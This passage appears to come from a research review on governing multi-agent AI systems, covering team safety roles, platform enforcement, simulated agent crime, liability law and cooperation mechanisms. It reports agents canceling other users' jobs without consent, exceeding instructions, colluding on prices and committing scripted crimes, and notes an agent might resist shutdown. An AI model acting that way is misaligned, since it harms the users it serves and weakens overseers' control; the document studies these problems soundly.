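The group chat did not reliably help. On the sepsis task, it added 54 points with Mythos Preview but subtracted 3 with Opus 4.6. Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help either, even with instructions to look for safety problems in the whole system. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) gives one reason to distrust added reviewers. It reports that the reviewer listed first had the most influence on a group, and that reversing the order alone could restore up to 24 points of accuracy.

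Telling all eight coders that each was personally responsible for safety also failed to close the gap. It worked much better to make one of them the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and authorized to change anyone's code. The manager wrote the safety document, which stated the safety requirements, before dividing up the work.

The lead and the document seem to work in different ways. Most of the lead's advantage disappears among runs in which agents tested the program, noticed harm and tried to fix it equally often, which suggests that a lead helps by making sure somebody checks. The document's advantage hardly changes in the same comparison, so it probably makes each coder more cautious. These explanations rest on correlations, because the experimenters assigned the leads and documents but not the checking. On the news task, checking explained only 16% of the single agent's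 advantage, and a lead alone added almost nothing.

More caution isn't always better. A program that treats everybody catches every case, but it costs $4,000 per patient. So Srinivasan and colleagues aimed to bring teams back to the balance that a single agent strikes, rather than to reach the highest possible safety score. Their results come only from Claude models.

### One agent for each user or one for everybody

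People who share an office or a computing budget may each have their own agent, with goals that partly conflict. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared this arrangement with a single coordinator agent that served all the users. The separate agents could send each other messages or comments. In one setting, 4 to 16 researchers shared a nightly budget for running AI models that was too small for all their jobs. In another, four programmers wanted their fixes included in a software release before a deadline. In a third, urgent patients needed appointments at a fully booked clinic, which then had to rebook the patients they displaced. The table gives the value achieved as a share of the best possible plan and, for the clinic, the share of cases in which both the urgent and the displaced patient got a suitable appointment.

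| | Opus 5, one coordinator | Opus 5, one agent per user | Sonnet 5, one coordinator | Sonnet 5, one agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Software release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| Clinic | 84.3% | 70.5% | 74.2% | 65.3% |

As the number of researchers rose from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents canceled or shrank other users' jobs without consent an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually achieved more in total than runs without it. A rule against canceling other people's jobs would therefore protect each user but might lower the group's result.

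In several settings, the main thing the agents lacked was a clear rule about priorities. When the programmers' agents knew the release manager's order of priority and a lead agent dropped the least important fix, they reached 97% of the best plan with both models, more than the coordinator did. At the clinic, instructions to book urgent patients for the same day and to act on information from relatives raised success to 95.3% for Opus 5 and 91.8% for Sonnet 5, and neither gain required punishing an agent.

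In a fourth setting, written instructions were not enough. Users' agents filled a shared food order or booked a group trip, and one user had a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. The request almost always reached the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent checked out before reading it. Written house rules against early checkout helped the Claude teams, but they still did well below the coordinator's level. Paliskara and colleagues also reran orders that had failed. With Opus 5, the agents honored the request in 45.5% of reruns with no changes to the setup, and in 47.4% when only a lead agent could check out. When the software blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages, the figure rose to 73.1%. With Sonnet 5, the block raised it from 30.3% to 62.3%.

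A platform that connects agents with different owners can also use such a block, because it doesn't require access to anyone's prompt. Competing businesses seem less likely to use a single coordinator, since they would all have to show it their plans.

### What a platform between owners can do

A platform has six main tools.

| Tool | What the platform does | Prevention or deterrence | Main weakness |
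|---|---|---|---|
| Admission | Accepts only agents whose operators meet its conditions | Prevention | Can exclude honest newcomers and competitors |
| Refusal | Blocks a forbidden action before it takes effect | Prevention | Software has to be able to recognize the action |
| Deposits | Takes money from an agent that breaks a rule | Deterrence | Small deposits don't cover large harms |
| Logs | Records which agent did what | Supports both | Has no effect unless somebody uses it |
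| Dispute panels | Decides contested cases | Deterrence | Takes time and makes mistakes |
| Expulsion | Bars an offender from the platform | Both | The offender may go elsewhere or return under a new name |

Refusing requests changes the shared data service most directly. If the platform cuts off every agent at the request limit, nobody can flood the service, and both agents earn 2. The platform doesn't need to detect a breach, attribute it or choose a penalty. But an operator with ten accounts gets ten times the limit, so refusal depends on the platform being careful about which accounts it admits.

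Many early platforms have had loose admission rules. An updated version of *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) describes marketplaces for agents' work that appeared in early 2026, such as ClawGig and WORQ. Some hold payments until a job is done, but new agents can join cheaply, and the sites do little to verify them. *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks* (2026) explains how errors in admission and payment can compound. A fraudulent agent that gets in can distort the rankings that steer customers, and a wrong payment decision can corrupt the reputation records used for later admissions. Admission can also be too strict. *Delegation Rights* (2026) accepts that platforms may restrict agents to prevent fraud, protect privacy or limit system load, but points out that a ban on all users' agents can also shield a platform from competition.

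Refusal can also prevent honest mistakes. Reid and colleagues recommend that platforms require a fixed format for messages, so that a booking agent can't process a flight request with no departure airport. Even with a fixed format, two firms may mean different things by the same "deadline" field. Platforms can ration a shared resource, and slow or pause all agents when total use gets too high. In a trade, a platform can deliver the goods and the payment at the same time, as the mediator in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026) does when both sides let it handle the exchange.

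Deposits are useful because software often can't tell in advance whether work will be good enough. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) describes a system in which an agent puts down a deposit before it starts a job. The buyer then has a limited time to challenge the result and must match the deposit to do so. If the two can't agree, a panel decides who forfeits their deposit.

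The matching deposit discourages false complaints, provided the panel is accurate. Suppose a job costs $50, each side deposits $100, and the winner gets the loser's deposit. A buyer that falsely rejects good work gains $150 if the panel wrongly agrees, because it keeps the $50 and collects the seller's deposit. If the panel rules correctly, the buyer loses its $100 deposit. With a panel that is right 90% of the time, a false complaint loses the buyer $75 on average (0.1 × 150 − 0.9 × 100). At 60% accuracy the buyer breaks even, and below that false complaints are profitable.

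Human associations run panels of this kind. Ellickson describes those of the Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, which settle more than 100 disputes a year over who gets credit on screen. The panels usually have three members, who know the work better than a judge would and can decide before the film comes out. For agents, even a quick human panel may be slow. Reid and colleagues therefore suggest that large deals have a cancellation period, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes rollbacks, tools that undo an agent's actions, such as a payment, though they can't undo the disclosure of a trade secret to a competitor.

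Expulsion is the most severe when the offender has no alternative to join. Suppose an agent earns 2 points per round on the data service and expects to use it for ten more rounds. If expelled, it loses 20 points if there is no other service, but only 5 if it can earn 1.5 points per round on a rival service. Ellickson makes the same point about sports leagues, whose bans are powerful because each league usually has a monopoly on its sport.

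Some platforms don't use these tools. *Infrastructure for the Agentic Web* (2026) reports that platforms for running agents, including Agentverse, which it examines, have few built-in controls over what the agents do.

### Refusing a crime and punishing it

Hyland-Wood and colleagues compared prevention with deterrence in their simulated town of ten Grok agents. They ran four studies totaling 79 runs, and each run lasted two or three simulated days. The studies used CoordX, a protocol under which every action leaves a signed entry in a record that no one can change. Software can check an entry against a rule before the action takes effect and block the action if the rule forbids it.

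In the first study's three runs where the software refused every crime, it blocked 87 attempts and no crime took place. When the software signed actions but refused none, the town was as unstable as it was with no record at all. When the software set a limited allowance for each type of crime, no run exceeded it. In one of these runs, however, the agents used up their allowance for intimidation and switched to punching, so a rule has to cover both the forbidden act and its substitutes. Refusal also could not keep the agents alive. One crime-free town collapsed because its agents ran out of energy.

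In the second study, some towns punished crimes instead of refusing them. An agent could report a crime at the police station, and the offender received a penalty if the report was proven. In towns without a signed record, a true report succeeded at random, with a probability equal to the rate at which New South Wales police take legal action over similar crimes. For intimidation, the most common crime, that rate was 48.6%, the same figure used in the earlier calculation. In towns with a signed record, every true report succeeded. The table adds up five runs of each kind.

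| | Crimes | Crimes by agents other than Anchor | Reports | Proven reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement | 191 | 39 | 3 | 0 |
| Punishment, witnesses | 267 | 18 | 43 | 17 |
| Punishment, signed record | 260 | 9 | 11 | 11 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The towns with punishment had more crime than those with no enforcement, but individual runs varied too much to show that punishment caused it. Among the towns with the signed record, one had 123 crimes and another had 2. Anchor, the agent instructed in its profile to create conflict, committed nearly all the crimes. The other agents committed fewer crimes in the towns with punishment, as would be expected if punishment deterred them.

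Punishment also had little chance to work, because few agents walked to the police station. In the towns with witnesses, 17 of 267 crimes led to a proven report. At 210 points per proven report, the average penalty per crime was 17/267 × 210, or about 13 points, far below the 80 points that an intimidation gained the offender. With the signed record, the average penalty was about 9. (Both figures treat every crime as an intimidation.)

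In the third study, the researchers let agents report from anywhere, and the share of crimes reported rose to about one in three. Witnesses proved 21 of 50 reports (42%), while the signed record proved 36 of 39 (92%), and the other three reports matched no crime. Towns with the record had 118 crimes, compared with 154 in towns without it, and had fewer crimes in four of the five pairs of runs. Agents other than Anchor committed 11 crimes with the record and 28 without it. But the researchers also told those agents in their prompts that a reported crime would always be proven, so the announcement may have mattered as much as the proof.

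Crime was still worthwhile, because the expected penalties calculated earlier, about 69 points with the record and 34 with witnesses, were both less than the 80-point gain. With one crime in three reported, deterring crime would have required a penalty above 80/0.33, or about 242 points, with the record, and above 80/(0.33 × 0.486), or about 499, with witnesses. Better proof therefore lets a platform deter the same crime with about half the penalty, so an innocent agent loses less if the platform punishes it by mistake.

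A higher penalty would probably not have stopped Anchor, which kept offending after nearly every sanction. Anchor came close to what *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) calls a "troll", an agent that breaks a rule because it wants the sanction and the attention. To stop such an agent, a platform has to refuse the prohibited action or expel the agent. Relying on punishment also put the agents that reported offenders at risk. In the third study, offenders committed 32 crimes against agents that had reported them. Refusing an action requires no report, so it avoids this risk.

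These results are narrower than the number of runs suggests, because the studies relied on one model and essentially one offender, with only three to five runs per condition. A population with many ordinary offenders might respond to punishment much better. The finding that refusal works depends less on the model, because a blocked action can't take effect regardless of the agent's goals. But that follows from the software's design, so the experiment mainly confirms that the software worked as intended.

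Refusal also has a drawback that the crime counts don't measure. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a driverless taxi that breaks the speed limit because its passenger has a medical emergency. The taxi can speed and have the violation justified later if the penalty is a fine, but not if a device makes speeding impossible. They propose that institutions sort deliberate violations by their reasons. An institution would waive the penalty for a justified exception. It would punish an open protest but also record it as a sign that the rule may need to change. On the data service, a hard limit could stop a hospital's agent in an emergency. The platform could let the agent exceed the limit and review the case afterward, but the platform would then be relying on deterrence again.

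In the simulated town, refusal removed four of the agents' 39 tools. Honest work didn't require those four, so removing them was an easy choice. Real tools often have both good and bad uses, which makes the choice harder. Hyland-Wood and colleagues cite CaMeL, a security system that restricts what a single agent can do with untrusted data. Agents solved 77% of a set of tasks with CaMeL and 84% without any defense.

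### When the host cheats

A platform's owner may have its own agents on the platform, as the cheating host described earlier did. Hyland-Wood and colleagues' fourth study compared that host with an honest host and with three organizations that shared the host's tasks. In the runs with a host, the organization that employed Anchor had sole charge of refusing crimes, keeping the log and judging reports. When it cheated, it filed false reports, let its own agents commit crimes and deleted the evidence. The table gives totals for five runs of each kind.

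| | Crimes | Refused attempts | False reports upheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest host | 0 | 69 | None filed |
| Cheating host | 71 | 6 | 55 of 55 |
| Shared checks, all honest | 0 | 88 | None filed |
| Shared checks, one organization cheats | 0 | 129 | 0 of 55 |

Under shared checks, each organization ran its own copy of the checking software. An action took effect only if every organization except the acting agent's own accepted it, so an organization could not approve crimes by its own agents. A report succeeded only if organizations other than the accused agent's own could find the signed entry for the crime. The false reports had no such entry, so the honest organizations rejected them all.

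Anchor committed all 71 crimes under the cheating host, and 39 of the victims belonged to the host organization. The host's agents filed 15 of the 42 complaints, and the host dismissed every one. By corrupting the log to protect one agent, the host also left its other agents unprotected.

The informal layers did not make up for the failure. Complaints from the other organizations' agents rose from 3 on the first day to 24 on the second, although none had succeeded. The researchers had expected these agents to give up on reporting or to retaliate. The agents hardly ever tried to retaliate against the host's agents, and no one proposed removing any of the host's agents from the town. Two simulated days may have been too short for them to notice the pattern, but a platform's users can't count on their agents to notice it quickly.

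The cheating was scripted, and the shared checks were designed to stop this kind of cheating. The agents could not attack the protocol itself. Two of the three researchers also designed the CoordX protocol, and all three designed its system of rules. They registered their plans in advance and published the code, the data and every run, which makes selective reporting harder but doesn't replace a test by outsiders.

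Shared checks could also create problems that the study did not test. If every other organization has to accept an action, one of them could block a competitor's legitimate trades. The program that ran the town counted the approvals honestly, but on a real platform, whoever runs that program could miscount them. And since each organization holds a copy of every entry, rivals could see each other's business. An honest host stopped crime just as completely without these drawbacks, so shared checks are worth using mainly when owners have good reason to distrust the host.

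Owners can also leave a host they distrust if a comparable platform exists. If none does, the host's monopoly makes expulsion a strong penalty and leaves members with little defense against unfair expulsion. Ellickson sees this as a reason for the law to protect members from abuse by their own association, particularly from unfair procedures.

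## External law

A member unfairly expelled from a platform can sue the platform's owner. So can an outsider, such as the defense contractor in Arbel and colleagues' story. A court can also take money from a firm that has left every private association, but it can't do much to an AI agent. Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, points out that under American agency law, only people, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and owe duties can legally act as someone's agent. Software isn't one of them. The law therefore acts on the people and firms behind an AI agent: the developer that trained its model, the company that sells it, and the operator that deploys it.

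### From harm to payment

Suppose a tenant in the European Union buys a home agent from a thermostat company, which built it on an AI developer's model. On a freezing night, an energy company's agent offers a discount for using less power. The home agent accepts and switches off the heating. The tenant gets hypothermia, a burst pipe ruins the furniture, and the discount never arrives.

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) lets people claim compensation from the makers of defective products, including software. It covers products that reach the market or enter service after December 8, 2026, so courts have yet to apply it to an agent. The tenant can claim for the illness, the wages lost because of it, and the furniture. The directive leaves purely financial losses, such as the missing discount, to other laws.

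The tenant also needs a defendant. The thermostat company qualifies as the manufacturer because it developed the agent and sells it under its own name. If a defect in the model made the agent defective, the AI developer is also liable, and the tenant can recover the full amount from either company. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer is liable as well. A shop becomes liable if it can't name a responsible firm in the EU within a month of the tenant's request.

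The thermostat company will probably blame the energy company's agent for talking its own agent into a bad deal. That defense is weak under the directive. When a court decides whether a product is defective, it considers how connected products could foreseeably affect it. If a defect and a third party's act together caused the damage, the manufacturer still owes the victim full compensation. These may be the directive's most important rules for agents that deal with strangers, because they give manufacturers a reason to protect their agents against manipulation.

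The tenant must prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Once the tenant shows that the claim is plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, such as the agent's logs. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. It also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the tenant shows that the defect or link is likely. The company can rebut these presumptions.

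A developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. Developers whose models behave in ways they didn't expect have an interest in this defense. They can't escape liability by arguing that the defect arose after the sale if it came from a software update under their control.

Finally, the company can't exclude its liability in the sales contract, but it can go bankrupt and be unable to pay compensation. Member states may set up compensation schemes for such cases, though the directive doesn't require them to.

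### Losses of money

Most of the failures between agents described in earlier sections would cost their victims only money, and many of the victims would be businesses. The directive gives no claim to a firm whose data service slows down or a buyer who pays too much, and it doesn't protect bank customers from unwanted payments. According to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026), JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13 that customers who give an agent their login details would bear the resulting losses themselves.

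Victims of such losses have to rely on contract law or on national rules about fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to make fault easier to prove, but withdrew it. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left, including the difficulty of dividing responsibility among the companies that contribute to an AI system. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that parties in the European Parliament that usually work together disagree about bringing such rules back.

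In the United States, claims of this kind depend mainly on state law. The AI LEAD Act, a bill that Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would treat AI systems as products and allow injured people to sue the developers under federal law.

### Who answers for an agent's choices

A claim based on fault requires a link between the AI agent's act and something a person or firm did wrong. Kolt looks for guidance in the rules on human agents but does not suggest that courts apply them directly to software. Under those rules, a principal (the party for whom an agent acts) is liable for wrongs the agent commits within its authority. The principal is also liable for carelessness in choosing, training or supervising the agent.

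Copying these rules could encourage operators to supervise their agents less, because a principal's liability for an agent's wrongs depends partly on how much control the principal has. Kolt would instead ask who could have prevented the harm and who can pay for it. In the heating example, the AI developer could have trained the model differently, and the thermostat company could have blocked the agent from turning off the heating in freezing weather. The tenant could have done much less to prevent the harm and probably has less money.

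Principals are generally liable only for foreseeable harm. Kolt doubts that this limit suits agents whose behavior is hard to predict. *Law at the Speed of AI* replies that courts require only the kind of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it happens. After several published incidents of agents exceeding their instructions, an operator can hardly call another one unforeseeable. The reply is convincing for familiar harms, such as a deleted database or an unauthorized payment. It is less convincing if agents from several companies together cause a new kind of harm.

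The law expects more care from a specialist than from a generalist, and a similar rule for AI would hold a medical agent to a higher standard than a general assistant giving the same advice. Kolt worries that large developers would then avoid specialized agents and leave them to smaller companies with fewer resources for safety.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal rejected the airline's argument that its chatbot, rather than the company, was responsible for the chatbot's statements. In *Mobley v. Workday*, also in 2024, a federal court in California allowed a claim to proceed that the seller of an AI tool for screening job applicants had acted as the employer's agent. A company that supplies software may therefore be liable along with the company that uses it.

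*Amazon v. Perplexity* raised the question of whose act it is when an agent uses a website. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, has an Assistant that shops for its users. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), Amazon alleged that the Assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, against Amazon's terms of service. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to stop, holding that the customers' permission was probably not enough without Amazon's.

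The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit lifted the order in August. It ruled that the user, not the AI tool, "accesses" the site under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal law against hacking, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. In September the court left this ruling in place, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

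The decision depended on how the Assistant works. It sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the Assistant "cannot operate wholly independently". A court might decide differently about an agent that shops for months without direction from its user. The case isn't over, because the appeals court sent it back to the district court (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026). For now, platforms that want to keep out other companies' agents get less help from anti-hacking law and must rely more on their own technical barriers.

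On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation over several alleged cyberattacks by OpenAI's agents and models. According to *Law at the Speed of AI*, the state alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed and tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about their safety. If the state wins, developers may be held responsible for what their agents do during tests, before the agents are sold.

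### Why the threat of a penalty may not reach the agent

Legal penalties are supposed to change behavior as well as compensate victims. Kolt examines three ways principals control human agents and finds problems with each when the agent is an AI.

Incentives work on people because people want money and freedom, but an AI agent may want neither. A developer could train it to care about its own bank balance, but then it might put that balance ahead of its user's interests, the conflict that the law of agency tries to prevent. An agent that valued its freedom might resist being shut down. Many failures also come from incompetence, which penalties can't fix.

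Monitoring becomes expensive when an agent acts faster than a person can read. The EU's AI Act requires human oversight in certain contexts, but Kolt cites the legal scholars Crootof, Kaminski and Price on the circularity of having people check systems meant to outperform them. Other AI agents could do the monitoring, but they may have the same flaws as the agents they monitor. Even if monitoring were perfect, someone would still have to act on the breaches it found.

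Enforcement against a human agent often means dismissal. An operator can shut down an AI agent far more easily than an employer can fire someone, unless the operator's business has come to depend on the agent. In that case, shutting it down may cost the operator more than the breach did.

These objections mostly concern penalties aimed at the agent. A firm that pays damages can still retrain or replace its agents, so the law's influence depends heavily on reaching the right firm. Kolt therefore also supports identifiers that show when an AI agent is involved in an activity, and logs of what the agent does.

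### Liability afterward or regulation beforehand

The state can make firms pay after an accident or tell them in advance what precautions to take. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, gives four tests for choosing between these approaches: who knows more about the risk, whether the responsible party could pay for the harm, whether it might escape a lawsuit, and how much each system costs to administer.

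Suppose an operator's agent has a 1% chance each year of causing $10 million in damage, and a safeguard that removes the risk costs $50,000 a year. The safeguard is worth buying because it prevents an expected loss of $100,000 a year. The table shows what different operators can expect to pay in damages without it.

| Operator's situation | Expected damages per year | Does the safeguard pay for the operator? |
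|---|---|---|
| Can pay in full and is certain to face a lawsuit | $100,000 | Yes |
| Has only $1 million | $10,000 | No |
| Faces a lawsuit after one accident in four | $25,000 | No |
| Has only $1 million and faces a lawsuit after one accident in four | $2,500 | No |

A rule requiring the safeguard would correct the last three cases. But it would also make the operator of an agent with a 0.1% chance of causing the damage spend $50,000 to prevent an expected loss of $10,000. Under liability, an operator that knew its own risk would make the right choice without a regulator.

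A firm usually knows its own business better than a regulator does, which is a reason to prefer liability to regulation. With AI agents, the developer knows how it trained the model and the operator knows what the agent is supposed to do, but neither may know how the agent will behave with strangers. Anthropic's tests gave no warning of the break-ins described earlier. A regulator that collected incident reports from many companies might notice a danger that each of them had missed, but it would still know little about any particular use of an agent.

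Liability does less to deter small operators who can't pay damages, which economists call the judgment-proof problem. Shavell (2008) discusses it in *Liability for Accidents*. This favors regulation for small operators. Agents make the problem worse, since a firm with a few thousand dollars can run software that could do millions of dollars in damage. Compulsory insurance would help, provided that insurers can estimate the risk well enough to set a premium.

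Regulation also has an advantage over lawsuits in many cases because those responsible for the harm may never be sued. A victim may not know that an agent was involved, the copy that caused the damage may no longer exist, and the operator may be abroad. Losses may also be too small for individual victims to sue. If an agent overcharges a million customers by $3 each, the total is $3 million, but nobody will sue alone over $3.

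Liability costs less to administer than regulation if accidents are rare, because courts act only when something goes wrong, whereas a regulator has to supervise harmless agents too. AI agents could reduce this advantage, because a dispute over a chain of agents from five companies may require five sets of logs and several expert witnesses, and a faulty agent can produce thousands of similar disputes in a day.

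In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983), Shavell shows that neither liability nor regulation alone generally leads to the right precautions, and that using both is usually better. This seems true for AI agents as well. A lawsuit can settle a traceable dispute between two solvent companies, but it is a poor safeguard against an agent that could do more damage than its operator could pay for. Shavell's 1983 working paper on liability and regulation similarly concludes that the state should directly constrain activities that pose serious dangers to health or the environment.

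The EU has begun to regulate in advance. The Commission and national authorities started enforcing the AI Act and its new transparency rules on August 2, 2026, according to EUbusiness' *EU starts to enforce AI Act rules and transparency requirements* (2026). One of the Act's transparency duties is to make sure people know when they are interacting with an AI system. It protects the tenant who chats with the energy company's agent but doesn't require that agent to identify itself to the tenant's agent.

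### Price-fixing without an agreement

Buyers need competition law to break up a cartel of sellers' agents, but Section 1 of the US Sherman Act prohibits only contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Sellers who match each other's prices without any agreement don't violate it. EU law also covers "concerted practices", in which competitors coordinate without a formal agreement, but it too lets sellers adapt independently to what their competitors do.

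The agents in Anthropic's pricing experiment coordinated whether or not they had a private channel, but only the private messages would give a prosecutor clear evidence of an agreement. A ban on matching prices would go too far, because honest competitors with the same costs often charge the same price.

Even when agents' messages are explicit, a court must still decide whether their operators took part. The EU's Court of Justice faced a similar problem in *Eturas* (2016). The administrator of a Lithuanian travel-booking system had sent travel agencies a message about a 3% cap on discounts, and the system then applied the cap. The court held that the message alone didn't prove that an agency knew of the plan. If an agency did know, a court could presume that it took part unless it distanced itself, for example by objecting publicly. An AI agent could read such a message and follow it without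 its operator ever seeing it. If operators could plead ignorance, they would have a reason not to read their agents' messages. Holding them responsible for what their agents read would remove that reason, but operators could then be liable even if their agents had ignored explicit instructions not to collude.

Some newer rules target pricing software. California's Assembly Bill 325, in force since January 2026, prohibits using a shared pricing algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm while coercing another business to adopt its recommended price. The law addresses sellers who hand their pricing to a common service. It fits less well when each seller runs its own agent and the agents arrive at the same high price by tracking each other's prices.

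### One judgment for many enforcers

Hadfield and Weingast argue in *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* that law can work not only through the state but also through ordinary people who punish offenders by refusing to deal with them. These people need a reason to punish and a shared view of what deserves punishment. An institution can supply that shared view by publicly defining what counts as a breach, even if it has no police.

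For example, a seller's agent that trades on two marketplaces might gain 15 points from a questionable practice, such as copying another agent's listings. It loses 10 points for each marketplace that expels it, so two expulsions are enough to deter copying but one is not. A marketplace that expels the agent also loses the fees it brings in, so neither wants to act unless it expects the other to do the same. If each marketplace decides for itself and has a 70% chance of treating copying as a breach, the agent's expected loss is 14 points, and copying is still worthwhile. If a court has publicly ruled that copying is a breach and both marketplaces follow the ruling, the agent loses 20 points, which is more than it gains.

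Reputation systems need this kind of agreement too. Marketplaces, insurers and buyers' agents could use a court's ruling to classify thousands of later cases that never reach a court. The law would then be useful even when it is too slow to handle each dispute.

In Hadfield and Weingast's model, an institution can play this role only if its rules have certain qualities, including stability, openness, universality and clarity. Agents that trade across borders may face courts that disagree, which would leave marketplaces still without a common set of rules. Hadfield and Weingast admit that they don't yet know how to build legal order where none exists. Their theory explains what common rules for agents would accomplish, but gives no reason to expect such rules to appear.

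### Legal checks at machine speed

Courts usually rule months or years after an act. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes applying part of the law before an agent acts, through a design called the Autonomy Under Law Architecture (AULA). A registry would link each agent to one or more identified people or companies. The agent would also carry a machine-readable legal document that sets out its authority, and software would check each act against it. The document could refer to the laws and court decisions in force at that moment. A responsible person could revoke the agent's authority at any time.

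Under AULA, the thermostat company could register the home agent with permission to accept discounts but not to turn off the heating in freezing weather. The software would refuse the energy company's offer, and a record would show whose agent made the offer and under what authority.

A program can easily check a temperature limit or a spending cap. Checking whether a message is misleading or a precaution is reasonable is much harder, because those terms require interpretation. If a language model does the interpreting, it may repeat the same mistake in thousands of cases before a judge sees one. *Law at the Speed of AI* lists drafting errors and agents outside the system among the limits, and its open questions include who would govern the registry, how the system would withstand attacks, and what legislation it needs. Nobody has yet tested whether the architecture works in practice. The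 registry's operator would also have much the same power over agents as a platform's host, including the power to shut out a competitor.

*Distributed Legal Infrastructure for a Trustworthy Agentic Web* (Chaffer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes spreading this power among many institutions. Each agent would have a permanent identity that its owner can't transfer. Machine-readable rules would limit what the agent may do, and decentralized arbitration would settle disputes quickly. Insurance and disclosure rules would give operators a reason to behave, and an agent's record and any rulings against it would follow it across platforms.

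They compare this with maritime law, which has long treated a ship as a legal entity that can itself be held liable, so that there is something within reach to hold responsible even when the owner is far away or unknown. But a ship is valuable and can't be copied, so a port that seizes one can sell it. Seizing one copy of an agent gains a creditor nothing unless money or a valuable license is tied to the agent's identity.

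A permanent identity also solves only part of the problem of new names. If an owner can't transfer an identity, a fraudster can't buy one with a good record, but can still abandon a bad one and run the same software without it. To prevent that, banks, marketplaces and other agents would all have to refuse to deal with unregistered agents, even when one offers a better price. Both proposals depend on that refusal, but as in any boycott, each business gains if it keeps trading while the others refuse.

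## Experiments that compare layers on the same agents

Layers are hard to compare across experiments that use different models, payoffs and instructions. For example, reputation worked well among Ren and colleagues' 20 agents and badly on three public blockchains, but the participants and stakes had little in common. Three experiments from 2026 keep the agents the same and change what enforces cooperation. Two of them also test mediators and automatically enforced contracts.

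### How a mediator and a contract change the game

A mediator is a third party that acts for any agent that delegates its decision, following a plan that everyone knows in advance. On the shared data service, the plan could be to keep to the limit if both agents delegate and to flood if only one does. If B delegates, A earns 2 by delegating too but only 1 by flooding on its own, because the mediator then floods for B. If B doesn't delegate, the mediator floods for A, which is what A would have done anyway. Delegating is therefore never worse for A than acting alone, and it is better whenever B delegates.

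A contract changes the payoffs instead. Suppose both agents sign an agreement that whoever floods pays the other 2 points.

| | B keeps to the limit | B floods |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps to the limit** | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| **A floods** | 1, 2 | 1, 1 |

A now earns 2 by keeping to the limit and 1 by flooding, whatever B does. If both keep to the limit, nobody pays anything.

### Six models in four social dilemmas

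Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, in *CoopEval*, tested both mechanisms alongside repeated play and reputation. Their six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one with reasoning and one without. Each model had instructions to maximize its own points. The models played four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had the same payoffs as the data service.
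- The public goods game had three agents, who each put in 1 point or nothing, and the total grew by half. Each ended with 1.5 points if all contributed and 1 if nobody did.
- In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each named a price from 2 to 5. If the prices matched, both earned that price. Otherwise the cheaper seller earned its own price plus 2, and the other earned the same price minus 2. When both ask for 5, a seller that drops to 4 earns 6, and the same temptation recurs all the way down to 2.
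- In the trust game, an investor decided whether to entrust money to a partner, who decided at the same moment whether to share the proceeds. Each earned 10 if the investor invested and the partner shared, and 4 if neither did.

In repeated play, the same agents had an 80% chance of meeting again after each round, high enough to sustain cooperation in all four games. In the reputation games, partners changed every round. One version of the record showed the results of a partner's last few games, and a fuller version also covered the earlier games of that partner's opponents. For mediators and contracts, every agent proposed a design and the group voted on which one to use. A contract took effect only if every agent signed it.

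The table scales all results so that 0 is the payoff when everyone defects and 1 is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The last column shows the average after simulated selection, which is explained below.

| | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust game | Average | After selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mechanism | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
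| Repeated play | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, thinner record | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.32 | not computed |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.23 | not computed |
| Mediator | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Much of the lead for contracts comes from the public goods game. In the prisoner's dilemma they did only slightly better than repeated play, and in the trust game they did worse. The two players in the trust game face different temptations, and models other than Claude proposed contracts that made cooperation stable only 50% to 67% of the time. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026) also reports that agents do poorly in asymmetric bargaining.

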